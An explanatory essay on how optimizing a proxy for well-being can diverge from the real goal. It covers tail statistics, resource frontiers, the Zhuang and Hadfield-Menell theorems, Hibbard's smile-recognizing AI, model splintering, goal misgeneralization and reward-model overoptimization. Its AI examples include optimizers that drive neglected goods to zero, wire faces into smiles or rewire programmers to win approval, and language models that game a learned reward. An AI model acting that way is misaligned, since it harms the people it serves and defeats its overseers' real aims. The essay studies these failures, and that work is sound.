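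Making a measure more accurate for exceptional lives can even lead it to select a worse life. In an example from the discussion of Thomas and Kwa's post, the measure is exact for any life more than one standard deviation from the average, but its errors for ordinary lives are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 2. Extremely high scores then nearly always belong to ordinary lives with large errors, so the winner's true quality is nearly always at most one standard deviation above average. If the same error had applied to every life, the winner's expected quality would have risen without limit as the number of lives grew.

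The mathematics shows what follows from each type of error, but not how common each type is or which type pleasure has as a measure of well-being. In *Take Goodhart Seriously*, Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue that the strong form is plausibly the default for AI systems, because the conditions for better outcomes are narrow. The evidence from AI so far points the other way. Kwa and colleagues found that reward models, which score an AI system's answers, were consistent with light-tailed errors, and Gui and colleagues found few downturns in real data.

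There is almost no evidence about the extremes of well-being. Gui and colleagues show that a choice among *n* candidates depends mainly on the top 1/*n* of scores. With a million lives, that is the top millionth, but the survey by Margolis and colleagues had roughly one person in the top thousandth. Survey answers also have a maximum, so they cannot show a heavy tail. Pleasure itself might have a heavy tail if some sources of it, such as drugs or brain stimulation, are far more powerful than ordinary ones and bring nothing else of value. If people in constant bliss also stopped seeing friends or learning anything, the largest discrepancies between measures would occur in the lives that are worst in other respects, and this is the pattern that makes choosing by a single measure harmful.

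### When the tails stay together

Two measures can also remain linked at the extremes, which statisticians call tail dependence. *Testing the Gaussian Copula Hypothesis for Financial Assets Dependences* defines it as a limit. Some share of the lives above a high percentile for pleasure are also above that percentile on the second measure, and tail dependence is the value this share approaches as the percentile approaches 100.

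For two normal measures that are not perfectly correlated, the share of top lives on one measure that are also top lives on the other approaches zero as the cutoff gets stricter. With a correlation of 0.59, about 18% of the lives in the top 1% for pleasure are also in the top 1% for the second good. At a cutoff of one in a million, the share is only about 1%. That is still about ten thousand times what chance would produce, so the measures remain related even as the share approaches zero.

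The limit is above zero for the Student *t* distribution, a bell-shaped curve with heavier tails. *Statistical Modeling of Spatial Extremes* (2012) gives the formula

tail dependence = 2 × T(−√((ν + 1)(1 − *r*) / (1 + *r*))),

where ν, the number of degrees of freedom, is smaller for heavier tails, and T is the cumulative probability for a Student *t* distribution with ν + 1 degrees of freedom. With *r* = 0.59 and ν = 4, the result is 0.31. So however strict the selection, nearly a third of the most pleasant lives are equally exceptional on the second measure.

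This spreads the results out more but doesn't make selecting by pleasure any better on average, because the expected second score is still 0.59 times the pleasure score. Reversing the correlation's sign in the formula shows that about 0.7% of the most pleasant lives are equally extreme at the bottom of the second measure. A selector who looked at both scores could avoid those lives and find the ones that excel on both.

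Shared causes can produce a more helpful kind of tail dependence. Suppose that a cheerful temperament increases both pleasure and friendship, and that temperament has a heavier tail than anything else that affects either. The most pleasant lives would then nearly all belong to people with extraordinary temperaments, who would also have extraordinary friendships. Selecting by pleasure alone would sacrifice little friendship. War and hunger may be such shared causes at the bottom of the scale, as in Afghanistan. Nobody knows whether there is a similar shared cause at the top. Even if there is, it would protect only a selector that depends on it, not an optimizer that can produce pleasure in some other way.

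### Two people who learn the same word

Scott Alexander's *The Tails Coming Apart As Metaphor For Life* (2018) extends Lewis's argument from statistics to the meaning of words. Alexander imagines a child whose parents tell her that a millionaire with a loving family must be happy and that a prisoner in chronic pain must be sad. After enough examples she can use the word herself. But she cannot tell from the examples whether happiness is a high opinion of one's life or a lot of pleasant emotion, because the two went together in all of them. She will still have an opinion if someone asks her whether Finns or Costa Ricans are happier, even though the two measures ranked them differently in 2018.

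Another child could learn from the same examples and give the opposite answer. Alexander draws each person's concept as a line through the cloud of points, with happiness increasing along the line. One line puts Finland at 5 and Costa Rica at 4, while the other puts Costa Rica at 5 and Finland at 4.5. Both people think Costa Rica is obviously happier than North Korea. Alexander suggests that if their concepts diverge only slightly at the extremes, they might agree on 99.9% of questions and never discover that they mean different things.

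That figure would require an extremely high correlation. If the correlation is 0.59 and two people each rely on a different measure, they will disagree about 30% of randomly chosen pairs of lives, so disagreement is not confined to the extremes. In the middle of the range, though, people mostly disagree about close calls, and many comparisons are as easy as the one between the millionaire and the prisoner, while among the very best lives no easy comparisons are left.

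One of Alexander's readers proposed principal component analysis, a technique that finds the line along which the points vary most. Others replied that the technique could not show which measure matters more. A hedonist would have no reason to accept a line that weighted anything but pleasure.

When Alexander turns from happiness to morality, he begins to doubt his comparison with grip and arm strength. People with the strongest arms usually have a good grip, but a universe of euphoric nervous tissue has no comparable appeal to religious believers. He replaces the ellipse with a map of the San Francisco Bay Area's trains. The Red Line and the Green Line share a route between Balboa Park and West Oakland, so passengers can take either. After West Oakland, the Red Line goes to Richmond and the Green Line to Warm Springs, on opposite sides of the map. People learned their morality from cases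 on the shared stretch, so they could not tell from those cases which line they were on. Alexander thinks that by following his intuitions he is trying to follow every line at once, which is why either destination would appall him.

### From different winners to opposed ones

A reader called Robert L complained that the statistical argument cannot support this conclusion. He argued that when two correlated measures diverge at the extremes, the winner on one still does well on the other, whereas the ideal worlds of rival moral systems are complete opposites.

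Another reader, Simon_Jester, answered that it is the same process, but with a correlation close to zero. By the formula, however, if *r* is zero, the most pleasant of a million lives has an expected second score of zero, which is average rather than terrible. A reader called rui suggested that even a narrow ellipse looks round if you zoom in far enough on its tip, so the measures become unrelated among the very best lives. El-Mhamdi and Hoang's result shows that this is roughly right for normal distributions. But nearly all of those lives are well above average on both measures, so it matters little which one the selector picks.

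Robert L is therefore right about the ellipse. If two normally distributed measures are positively correlated, the life that scores highest on one is expected to score above average on the other. With a correlation of −0.59, the most pleasant of a million lives would be expected to score 2.87 standard deviations below average on the second measure, but the correlations that Margolis and colleagues measured among ordinary people were all clearly positive. The theories' ideals would be opposed only if the relation between the goods reversed somewhere between ordinary lives and extreme ones, or if the largest errors occurred in the worst lives. The train map illustrates such a reversal, which is a case of extremal Goodhart.

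However, the map is not evidence that a reversal will happen. Alexander chose two lines that end up far apart, and theories of well-being might diverge less. Beyond the range of ordinary lives, more pleasure might leave friendship and knowledge unchanged. With this kind of decoupling, a world optimized for pleasure would have as much friendship as before. The most pleasant world would be bad for friendship only if there were a trade-off, in which more pleasure meant less friendship.

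Whether there is a trade-off depends on what causes each good, for example on whether they compete for limited resources. Alexander's own example includes such competition, because matter turned into euphoric nervous tissue is no longer available to make worshippers.

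## Dividing a fixed budget between pleasure and other goods

An optimizer told to maximize pleasure has a reason to destroy friendship and knowledge only if they use up something it could turn into pleasure. If the goods compete for the same time, energy or matter, maximizing one pushes the others down to their minimum. This can happen even if the goods rise and fall together in every life studied so far. In surveys, happier people also tend to find their lives more meaningful, but almost all respondents could still gain in both happiness and meaning, so these results are weak evidence about what happens when one is maximized.

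### How two goods can be related

Two goods are *produced together* if the steps that raise one also raise the other, as when a beginning cellist plays better and enjoys it more each month. Goods are *decoupled* if raising one doesn't change the other. A softer mattress gives a historian more pleasure without changing how much history she knows. Goods *trade off* if raising one reduces the other, as when the cellist gives up an evening with friends to practice.

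Economists draw a similar distinction for workers with several tasks. As *Power and Limitations of Aggregation in Compound AI Systems* (2026) summarizes it, tasks are substitutes if effort on one makes further effort on the other harder, and complements if it makes that effort easier.

The relation between two goods can change. A cellist's first hour of practice each day adds to both her skill and her pleasure, but her eighth hour adds skill while straining her wrists and taking time from her friends. By then she may be close to her frontier, the set of outcomes in which no good can be increased without reducing another. If two goods are fully independent, the frontier is a single point where both are at their maximum. Otherwise it is a line of trade-offs, and what matters is how low each good falls along it.

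### One budget, three frontiers

Let *p* be a person's pleasure and *k* their achievement. On each scale, 0 means none and 1 means the most they could have if the whole budget went to that good.

Suppose first that pleasure, *p*, and achievement, *k*, can add up to at most 1, so that once the budget is used up, gaining a unit of pleasure requires giving up a unit of achievement. An optimizer that maximizes *p* reaches *p* = 1 and *k* = 0, while an even split gives *p* = *k* = 0.5.

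If instead *p*² + *k*² may not exceed 1, the frontier is a quarter circle. Maximizing *p* still leaves *k* at zero, but compromise now requires much less sacrifice. An even split keeps about 71% of each maximum, and accepting 99% of the possible pleasure allows 14% of the possible achievement, compared with only 1% on the straight frontier.

Suppose that pleasure depends on real achievement, so that *p* cannot exceed *k*. If the straight limit also applies, the most pleasant outcome is *p* = *k* = 0.5, because any further cut in achievement would reduce pleasure too.

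| Limit | Result of maximizing *p* | Best even split |
|---|---|---|
| *p* + *k* ≤ 1 | *p* = 1, *k* = 0 | 0.5 of each |
| *p*² + *k*² ≤ 1 | *p* = 1, *k* = 0 | 0.71 of each |
| *p* + *k* ≤ 1 and *p* ≤ *k* | *p* = 0.5, *k* = 0.5 | 0.5 of each |

The protection works in only one direction. Achievement doesn't depend on pleasure here, so an optimizer that maximized *k* would reach *k* = 1 and leave no pleasure. The protection also fails if people enjoy a false belief in their own success as much as real achievement, because the optimizer can then supply the belief and ignore the achievement.

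Researchers cannot tell from surveys of ordinary lives which limit is correct. Suppose everyone alive has between 0.1 and 0.4 of each good, and people with more pleasure nearly always have more achievement. Then *p* + *k* never exceeds 0.8 and *p*² + *k*² never exceeds 0.32, so nobody is near either limit. Researchers would find the same high correlation whether the frontier were a straight line, an arc or a single point.

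*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) makes the general point that a correlation between measures in observed outcomes differs from the effect of a policy that pursues one of them. It adds that stronger optimization need not be harmful, because the effect depends on the measure, the environment and the available choices.

Real people seem to be well inside the frontier. Many are ill, lonely, poor or short of sleep, and relieving any of these problems usually improves a life in several ways. The music teacher's hip operation gave her both less pain and more music. If she had already been on the frontier, she could have gained more of one good only by giving up some of the other.

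### Why a neglected good falls to its minimum

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, proved that the result for the straight and round limits holds much more widely. In their model, a person cares about several attributes of the world and gives a robot a proxy that mentions only some of them. The model assumes that:

- the person's utility, meaning how good the outcome is by their own standards, increases with every attribute;
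- the proxy increases with every attribute it mentions;
- all the attributes draw on a shared budget, so that raising any of them uses some of it and lowering any of them frees some;
- each attribute has a lowest possible value.

If the robot's optimization settles on a final state, every attribute omitted from the proxy is at its lowest value there. Suppose the proxy includes only pleasure, but some friendship remained in the final state. The robot could remove a little friendship and use the freed budget to increase pleasure. This would raise the proxy score, so the state could not have been final. The argument doesn't assume that the robot is hostile to friendship or mistaken about pleasure.

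A second theorem shows that utility eventually falls below any given level if some unmentioned attribute can fall far enough and a further condition holds. The condition is roughly that no change can continue indefinitely without becoming impossible or undesirable. It holds, for example, if each attribute matters less and less as it grows, the resources needed to raise it further never become negligible, and the attributes contribute separately to both utility and resource use.

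Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell describe a website that recommends content. Its designers care equally about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and the squares of the four scores can total at most 100. The best outcome is 5 on each, for a total of 20. If the system maximizes only revenue and engagement, and the other two scores fall to a minimum of zero, it reaches about 7.1 on each of the first two, for a total of 14.1. In the simulation, the total rose at first and later fell below its starting level, whichever two attributes the system was set to maximize.

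The second theorem makes some omissions from a well-being target more worrying than others. A person can't have less than zero knowledge or friendship, but suffering has no obvious upper limit. A target that includes achievement but omits freedom from pain could therefore do far more damage than one that includes pleasure but omits achievement.

Economists had already found something similar in human workers. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) credits Holmström and Milgrom (1991) with the basic result that people shift their effort toward the tasks an employer can measure. Here the shared budget is the worker's limited hours.

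### When the assumptions fail

The budget assumption fails when goods are produced together. If pleasure cannot exceed achievement and both are at 0.5, lowering achievement frees some resources but also lowers the limit on pleasure, so the robot cannot use the savings to increase pleasure. The assumption also fails for decoupled goods, because cutting one frees nothing that would help the other. In that case, a pleasure maximizer would have no reason to reduce friendship or to preserve it.

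One reviewer for NeurIPS, the conference that published the paper, objected to a different assumption, that utility increases with every attribute. Some theories of well-being reject this assumption. A hedonist gives knowledge no value of its own, and on Parfit's hybrid view more pleasure in something worthless may add nothing. But the philosopher Sven Neth points out in *Against Proxy Optimization* that the first theorem's proof requires only that the proxy increase with the attributes it includes, so the theorem holds despite the objection.

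Neth mainly criticizes the second theorem. He considers a world with happiness *x* and beauty *y*, neither of which can be negative, where 2ˣ + 2ʸ may not exceed 20 and the value of an outcome is *x* + *y*. The best outcome is about 3.32 of each, for a total of 6.64. Maximizing happiness alone gives 4.25 of happiness and no beauty. Someone who starts with 3 of each therefore loses 1.75, but someone who starts with 2 of each gains 0.25, despite losing all the beauty. The theorem's condition holds in both cases, so the theorem alone cannot show that optimizing a proxy makes things worse than they are now. Neth also thinks the condition is too strict, because it excludes any utility function with a lowest possible value.

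He proposes two replacements. If every best outcome includes more than the minimum of some neglected good, maximizing the proxy will not produce a best outcome. If the present world contains some neglected good, and every possible outcome with the minimum of that good is worse than the present, maximizing the proxy will make things worse.

Whether the stronger condition holds for well-being depends on how a theory combines goods. List theorists who think no amount of pleasure makes up for a life without knowledge or friends would accept it, while those who think enough pleasure makes up for anything could reject it.

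Including every good in the target does not ensure that each one is preserved. In *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) study proxies that increase with everything people care about but weigh the goods differently. They prove that such a proxy can guarantee a result at or below a given level of value exactly when some point on the frontier is that bad. For example, an AI system that runs a restaurant, and whose objective includes both the number of meals and customer satisfaction, might still serve as many meals as possible and sacrifice satisfaction completely.

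In the frontier example, a modest error in the weights is disastrous if the frontier is straight but tolerable if it is round. Suppose the target is 2*p* + *k*, so that achievement counts half as much as pleasure. On the straight frontier the optimizer still chooses *p* = 1 and *k* = 0, as it does whenever achievement has less weight than pleasure. On the round frontier it chooses about 0.89 of pleasure and 0.45 of achievement. Cross and colleagues prove only that bad proxies exist, and say they have no estimate of how likely training is to produce one.

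Optimizers that stay away from the frontier do less damage. Someone who starts with 0.3 of each good could hold achievement fixed and raise pleasure to 0.7 under the straight limit, or to 0.95 under the round one. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that holding constant the attributes the proxy omits prevents the loss, and that changing the proxy as conditions change can also help. Neth replies that people use proxies because they cannot measure everything they value, and that what they cannot measure is hard to hold constant.

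Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) reach a compatible conclusion in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* without assuming a shared budget. Under their conditions, a sufficiently capable agent with almost any fixed objective about outcomes causes a catastrophe, but limiting its capabilities by the right amount produces a valuable result.

### Meaning and pleasant emotion in human lives

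In *Contra Scott Alexander's "The Tails Coming Apart as Metaphor for Life"*, Alexey Guzey argues that meaning and positive emotion, two parts of a good life, trade off long before any extreme. He claims they are "perfectly negatively correlated", so that gaining a unit of one means losing a unit of the other. The most meaningful life, he says, is a constant struggle against adversity for an important goal. He quotes the chief executive of CircleUp, a start-up, who describes almost unbearable stress and being unable to stop thinking about work on a date with his wife, but also says that building the company gives him enormous energy.

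Some of Guzey's own examples don't fit his claim. He quotes a veteran who loved the Vietnam War and found it fun, and he imagines lives that are both very meaningful and very enjoyable. By the end he retreats from the claim, writing that nobody can survey every way to live and that people will pick the examples that suit their story.

*Some key differences between a happy life and a meaningful life* (Baumeister, Vohs and colleagues, 2013) seems at first to support him. It surveyed 397 American adults three times over a month, asking how happy they were and how meaningful their lives were, and let them decide what the words meant. Happiness and meaning correlated at 0.63 in one survey and 0.70 in another, which rules out a perfect negative relation in this group. But stress, worry and bad events were associated with less happiness and more meaning.

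These opposite signs come from partial correlations, which compare people who are equal in some other respect. The figures for happiness compare people whose lives are equally meaningful, and the figures for meaning compare people who are equally happy. The simple correlations, which compare everyone, look quite different:

| Item | Happiness (equal meaning) | Meaning (equal happiness) | Happiness (simple) | Meaning (simple) |
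|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of time feeling good | 0.65 | 0.06 | 0.75 | 0.51 |
| Stress | −0.47 | 0.18 | −0.47 | −0.17 |
| Number of bad events | −0.38 | 0.18 | −0.35 | −0.09 |
| Time spent worrying | −0.24 | 0.11 | −0.22 | −0.06 |
| Helping people in need | −0.06 | 0.23 | 0.11 | 0.24 |

Baumeister and colleagues give the simple correlations for helping. The other simple correlations are estimates derived from the partial correlations, assuming that happiness and meaning correlate at 0.63. By these estimates, people who felt good more of the time found their lives considerably more meaningful, and people under stress found theirs slightly less meaningful. Stress goes with more meaning only among people who are equally happy, perhaps because a stressed person who is as happy as a relaxed one has something that makes up for the stress, such as work they believe in.

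Helping others shows how the two kinds of correlation can mislead. People in the survey who helped others more were a little happier overall. Baumeister and colleagues suggest that helping makes people happier by making life more meaningful, and that without this benefit, helping might slightly reduce happiness. An optimizer could exploit such a pattern by finding a way to produce the happiness without the helping, which the people in the survey could not do.

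Baumeister and colleagues acknowledge that their results are tentative because they tested so many correlations that some would have looked significant by chance. The British Psychological Society notes that the findings may be specific to North America and may depend on how each participant understood happiness and meaning. However, Padgett and colleagues also found a positive link between meaning and life satisfaction, on average, across the 22 countries they studied.

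Scientific American's *The Differences between Happiness and Meaning in Life* reports that happiness and meaning are strongly correlated, but it also describes substantial trade-offs between seeking one and seeking the other. Both claims can be true because people who have not reached the most their budget allows can gain both, for instance by recovering from an illness or making a friend, and differences of this kind produce a positive correlation. Someone who has already committed every waking hour may have to choose between them.

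A positive correlation is possible even if everyone has to choose. Suppose that Ann and Ben each have 10 units of energy to divide between pleasure and meaning, while Cleo and Dan each have 30:

| Person | Pleasure | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Ann | 6 | 4 |
| Ben | 4 | 6 |
| Cleo | 18 | 12 |
| Dan | 12 | 18 |

None of the four people can gain a unit of one good without giving up a unit of the other, which is the exchange Guzey describes. Yet the correlation across them is 0.67, about what Baumeister and colleagues found, because Cleo and Dan have more of both goods. For the same reason, rich people tend to own both larger houses and better cars, although money spent on a house can't also be spent on a car.

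Guzey could therefore be right about the choices facing an overworked executive and still be wrong about how meaning and pleasure are correlated across a population. To measure the trade-off, researchers would have to follow people as they moved time or effort from one good to the other. Parents are close to a natural example. Those who spent more time on child care found their lives more meaningful than equally happy parents who spent less, but among parents who found their lives equally meaningful, time spent on child care had almost no association with happiness. This suggests that the two goods are imperfectly linked, but hardly that people gain one by giving up an equal amount of the other.

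### Minds that someone designs

People who seek pleasure often get other goods along with it, partly because they have few direct ways to get pleasure. Suppose an hour with friends produces one unit of friendship and two of pleasure, and the only alternative, an hour of television, produces one unit of pleasure. A pleasure maximizer with 16 waking hours would spend all of them with friends. If a device then became available that produced ten units of pleasure an hour and no friendship, the maximizer would use it all day, and friendship would fall from 16 units to zero. Time with friends would be as enjoyable as before, but each hour of it would produce eight fewer units of pleasure than an hour with the device.

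A designer of artificial minds could loosen many links in this way, for example by creating a being that feels triumph without having done anything. Loosening a link adds new options without removing the old ones. If a designer removes the rule that pleasure may not exceed achievement, the balanced outcome of 0.5 each is still available under the straight limit, and only the pleasure-maximizing outcome changes, to *p* = 1 and *k* = 0. Greater freedom of design therefore makes the choice of target matter more, but it doesn't make good all-round lives harder to create.

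A designer who could choose what a mind wants as well as what it enjoys might find it easier to satisfy hedonism, desire theory and objective list theory together. A being that discovered important truths, wanted above all to discover them and took intense pleasure in doing so would score highly on all three. Desire fulfillment looks especially easy to add, since a designer could match a being's desires to whatever life it was going to have. But a designer could also create a blissful, ignorant being that wanted nothing but bliss. Hedonists and desire theorists might both approve of that life, and only list theorists would object.

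Whether one design can be best on every theory depends on whether the goods have maximums. Suppose the most pleasure a mind can feel takes 5% of its energy and the greatest possible achievement takes 90%. Both fit within the budget, so the frontier is a single point, the design with the maximum of each. Cross and colleagues call regions without harmful proxies "sturdy", and this would be one, because any target that increases with both goods leads to the same design. But they consider such regions unnatural. If more energy always produces more pleasure, even a very efficient mind has to give up some pleasure for its achievements.

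A target that mentions only pleasure would not reliably produce the all-round design in either case. If including achievement doesn't reduce pleasure, designs with and without it score equally well. If it reduces pleasure by even 1%, the design without it scores higher. On the round frontier, raising pleasure from 99% to 100% of its maximum reduces achievement from about 14% of its maximum to zero.

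## A program that learns happiness from examples

A program that learns what happiness is from examples of happy people cannot determine which of their features matters. Smiles, pleasant feelings, approval of one's life and good circumstances mostly occur together, so a rule based on any one of them fits the examples. If someone then tells the program to produce as much happiness as possible, it will favor whatever scores highest by the rule it learned, which may be a case where these features no longer occur together. Experiments on language models show a similar failure, in which optimizing a learned measure often improves results on the real goal at first and then makes them worse. Today's models can use the word "happy" as people do, which rules out the crudest mistakes but not subtler ones.

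### Smiling faces

In 2001 the computer scientist Bill Hibbard proposed a way to make superintelligent machines love people. Simple machines would first learn to recognize happiness in human faces, voices and body language. Engineers would then build the result into more intelligent machines as their basic motive, so that human happiness would reinforce whatever behavior led to it.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of advanced AI, used this proposal as an example of technical failure in *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (2008), a chapter in *Global Catastrophic Risks*. He imagined a neural network that had learned to tell smiling human faces from frowning ones, and asked whether it would also classify a tiny picture of a smiley face as a smile. If so, a superintelligence motivated to produce whatever the network classified as a smile might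 fill the galaxy with molecular smiley faces. While the system was weak, it could get smiles only by pleasing people, so it would seem to work. In his contribution to Edge's *What Do You Think About Machines That Think?* (2015), Yudkowsky added that the system's designers would take this early success as experimental support for their method.

Hibbard (2006) responded to a draft of the chapter in *Reply to AIRisk*. He thought it contradictory to imagine an AI intelligent enough to control the galaxy but unable to tell a tiny smiley face from a human face. Yudkowsky replied in *Magical Categories* that being able to tell two things apart doesn't determine whether both belong to a category. Someone sorting artworks, for example, would say the Mona Lisa is smiling, although she is only paint. Hibbard excludes the molecular faces because he knows what he wants the machine to do, and the photographs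 don't contain that knowledge.

Yudkowsky illustrates this with a small training set of three smiles labeled positive and various frowns, cats and vehicles labeled negative. A rule that accepts molecular smiley faces fits these labels as well as a rule that rejects them, because the set contains no such faces. More photographs would eliminate some rules but leave an enormous number. There are 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶ possible black-and-white images of 256 by 256 pixels, and every way of dividing them into two groups is a possible concept. The rule a program learns depends on its inductive bias, its built-in tendency to prefer some rules to others.

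Hibbard's plan would not be safe even if the machine learned exactly what a human smile is, because smiling is only a proxy for happiness. Yudkowsky points out that a powerful machine could wire real faces into permanent smiles.

### How a concept splinters

Until the twentieth century, people could define death as the heart stopping, because permanent unresponsiveness and the decay of the brain always followed. Surgeons then learned to stop a heart and restart it. In *Concept Extrapolation*, Franklin, Gorman and colleagues (2023) imagine a police AI that still uses the old definition and arrests heart transplant surgeons for causing deaths. Most people now define death by the brain instead, and would have to revise the definition again if doctors learned to rebuild brains.

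Stuart Armstrong, one of Franklin's co-authors, named this problem model splintering in 2020. He defines a model as a set of features, a set of environments where the model holds, and probabilities that connect the features. Newtonian mechanics, for example, has features such as mass and velocity, and holds at speeds far below that of light. A refined model covers the same environments at least as well and may add new features or environments.

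A reward is a score for how good an outcome is. Designers who defined a reward on the old features need a version for the refined model that gives the same scores wherever the old reward applied. Usually several versions do. The reward splinters if simple, natural versions give clearly different scores somewhere in the refined model. Adding features doesn't splinter the reward by itself, because the versions still agree if the new features never separate. Armstrong restricts the test to simple versions because anyone could invent a contrived one that makes an exception for a single object. How simple a version must be, and how large a disagreement matters, are questions of degree.

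To apply this scheme to happiness, suppose a program starts with a single feature, "happy", and later learns to distinguish four: smiling, pleasant feeling, approval of one's life, and good circumstances such as health and friends. A 1 means the feature is present and a 0 means it is absent.

| Case | Smiling | Pleasant feeling | Approval | Good circumstances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Happy person in the training data | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
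| Unhappy person in the training data | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Person whose face someone has fixed in a smile | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Motionless person on a pleasure drug | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Contented person whose friends are all pretending | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Any weighting of the four features that adds up to 1 gives the correct score in the first two rows. For example, a rule could give pleasant feeling a weight of 1, approval and circumstances ½ each, and smiling −1. It scores the happy person 1 + ½ + ½ − 1 = 1 and the unhappy one 0, so it fits all the training data even though smiling lowers the score.

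The rules give different results in the last three rows, and so do the theories of well-being. A hedonist would apply the reward to pleasant feeling, a list theorist would give weight to real friends, and a desire theorist would treat approval as only a rough guide to whether people get what they want. The theories are thus different ways of extending a concept people learned from ordinary lives.

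Averaging the four features fails as a compromise if the program can produce them separately. Suppose a smile takes 1 unit of resources to produce and each of the other three features takes 5. A fully happy person then takes 16 units and scores 1. With the same 16 units, the program could make 16 smiling faces that have none of the other features. Each face would score ¼, for a total of 4.

Real training data would be less uniform than the first two rows. Some people smile when they are miserable, and Margolis and colleagues found only moderately strong correlations between pleasure and other goods in their survey. Such examples help if they are labeled correctly, but a person labeling photographs sees only faces and will label a convincing false smile as happy. Labels drawn from existing lives also won't include kinds of life that nobody has lived yet.

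Armstrong expects the concept of happiness to split into parts, as honor already has. People in honor cultures thought of honor as one thing, but it combined reputation, chastity, personal integrity, revenge and more. If Homer had told a machine to increase people's honor, it would have been unclear which of these to increase once they separated. Armstrong lists features that we would expect a happy person to have, among them friends, health, interesting thoughts, a continuous memory and a body made of carbon compounds. A happy being clearly doesn't need a carbon body, and a statue of a happy person clearly isn't happy. But Armstrong thinks we can't tell from our present concept whether a being is happy if it feels pleasure without any continuous experience or sense of identity.

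### When to ask and when to hold back

Concept extrapolation means extending a concept learned in familiar conditions to new conditions in a way that people who use the concept would accept. Armstrong proposes that a system work out several natural versions of its reward and compare them. In the music teacher's case, every version rewards the hip operation, so the system can go ahead. The versions give conflicting results for a drug that brings bliss but ends her interest in music and friends, so the system should ask people which version they meant. The more the results conflict, the more cautious the system should be.

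Features that never varied in training need separate treatment. If all the examples, happy and sad, showed humans, the labels don't prevent a program from replacing people with smiling robots. Armstrong suggests penalizing outcomes that would have been improbable under the original model. A strict penalty would prevent almost any change. If a self-driving taxi learned from yellow taxis, the penalty would apply as much to changing its color as to letting its passengers die. Designers would therefore have to choose which features may change, and when the target is welfare, that choice already involves a view about what matters in a life.

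Asking people works only if they know the answer. Armstrong distinguishes between cases where people have a clear preference that the system hasn't learned and cases where people themselves are undecided. Asking more questions solves the first problem, but when people are undecided, it may only reveal their disagreement.

A machine can also make people's answers its target. In 2004 Hibbard revised the proposal so that expressions of human agreement would reinforce the machine's definition of happiness. Yudkowsky objected that the machine might then mass-produce things that resemble programmers saying yes. In *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip*, Loosemore (2014) argues that this kind of scenario is incoherent, because a system that must check with its programmers before acting could not rewire their brains without asking first. That is a good reply if the system must check before every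 action, but if it instead tries to increase the approval it receives, rewiring the programmers is one way to do so.

### Tests with images and games

Programs that learn from examples do make this kind of mistake. Franklin and colleagues mention an image classifier that seemed to detect collapsed lungs but had learned to detect chest drains, the tubes doctors insert to treat the condition. They also describe agents trained on CoinRun, a video game whose reward is a coin at the right end of each level. When researchers moved the coin, the agents tended to ignore it and run to the right. Langosco, Koch and colleagues distinguish this from a loss of ability in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, because the agents still played competently but pursued the wrong goal. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) stress that this can happen even if the designers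 specified the reward correctly.

In 2022 Aligned AI, a company Armstrong co-founded, released HappyFaces, a test of whether a program can recognize that its examples are ambiguous. *Benchmark for successful concept extrapolation/avoiding goal misgeneralization* describes the test, which uses pictures of faces with a word written across them. In the labeled pictures, smiling faces always carry the word "HAPPY" and other faces the word "SAD", so the labels could refer to the expression or to the text. A second, unlabeled set includes some pictures in which the face and word conflict. From these two sets, a program must produce two classifiers, one for expressions and one for text. A person can then show which one they wanted by labeling a single conflicting picture.

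The test pictures include equal numbers of all four combinations of face and word. A program that learned only the text would get every text question and half the expression questions right, an average of 75%, so only scores above that show progress. The task is harder when fewer of the unlabeled pictures show a face and word that conflict. An earlier method, DivDis, worked best when about half of them did. Aligned AI's own method scored 92.5% with conflicts in only 10% of the pictures, and averaged 90.3% across rates from 0 to 30%. Armstrong later reported that an algorithm called ACE could also separate expressions from colored bars, although a bar is a much simpler feature to learn than a smile.

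A commenter objected that HappyFaces has more to do with sorting pictures into groups than with handling new conditions, since a program could divide the unlabeled pictures into four clusters and then check which two matched the labeled ones. Aligned AI replied that it meant the test as a toy model of a tool to help engineers notice when features separate in a working system. The objection matters more for well-being, because HappyFaces has two features, the conflicting pictures already exist, and anyone can say whether they meant the face or the word, while a designer of new kinds of minds would have none of these advantages.

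### Measuring over-optimization

Developers of language models often train a reward model, a program that predicts which of two answers people would prefer, and then optimize the language model to score well on it. This resembles Hibbard's plan, with human preferences in place of smiles. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made the first careful measurements of what happens when developers optimize too heavily for the reward model's score.

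Human judgments are expensive, so Gao and colleagues used a large reward model in place of human judges. This "gold" model had 6 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network, and compared 100,000 pairs of answers. The researchers trained smaller proxy models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these comparisons. They then optimized a language model against each proxy in two ways and checked the results with the gold model. The first method, *best-of-n*, generates *n* answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. The second, reinforcement learning, adjusts the language model to raise that score.

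In both cases the gold score first rose and then fell while the proxy score kept rising. Let *d* be the distance between the optimized model and the original, defined as the square root of a standard measure of how far its answers have shifted, the KL divergence. The average gain in gold score, *R*, closely followed these curves:

best-of-*n*: *R* = *d*(α − β*d*)

reinforcement learning: *R* = *d*(α − β log *d*)

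The constant α describes the early improvement and β the damage that builds up later. The best-of-*n* curve peaks at *d* = α/(2β) and returns to zero at twice that distance, where the optimized answers are no better than the originals. For reinforcement learning, the gain disappears at about 2.7 times the peak distance.

With best-of-*n*, the KL divergence is log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*, so *d* grows slowly and the decline can take a long time to appear. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, the formula gives:

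| Answers to choose from | Gain in gold score |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.83 |
| 150 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 0.66 |
| 24 million | 0 |

Someone who tested this system only up to 1,000 answers would see almost no decline. Gao and colleagues chose their best-of-*n* formula using data for up to 1,000 answers, and it correctly predicted their results for 60,000.

Larger proxy models and more comparisons produced better gold scores. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were little better than chance. Using a larger language model did not make over-optimization worse.

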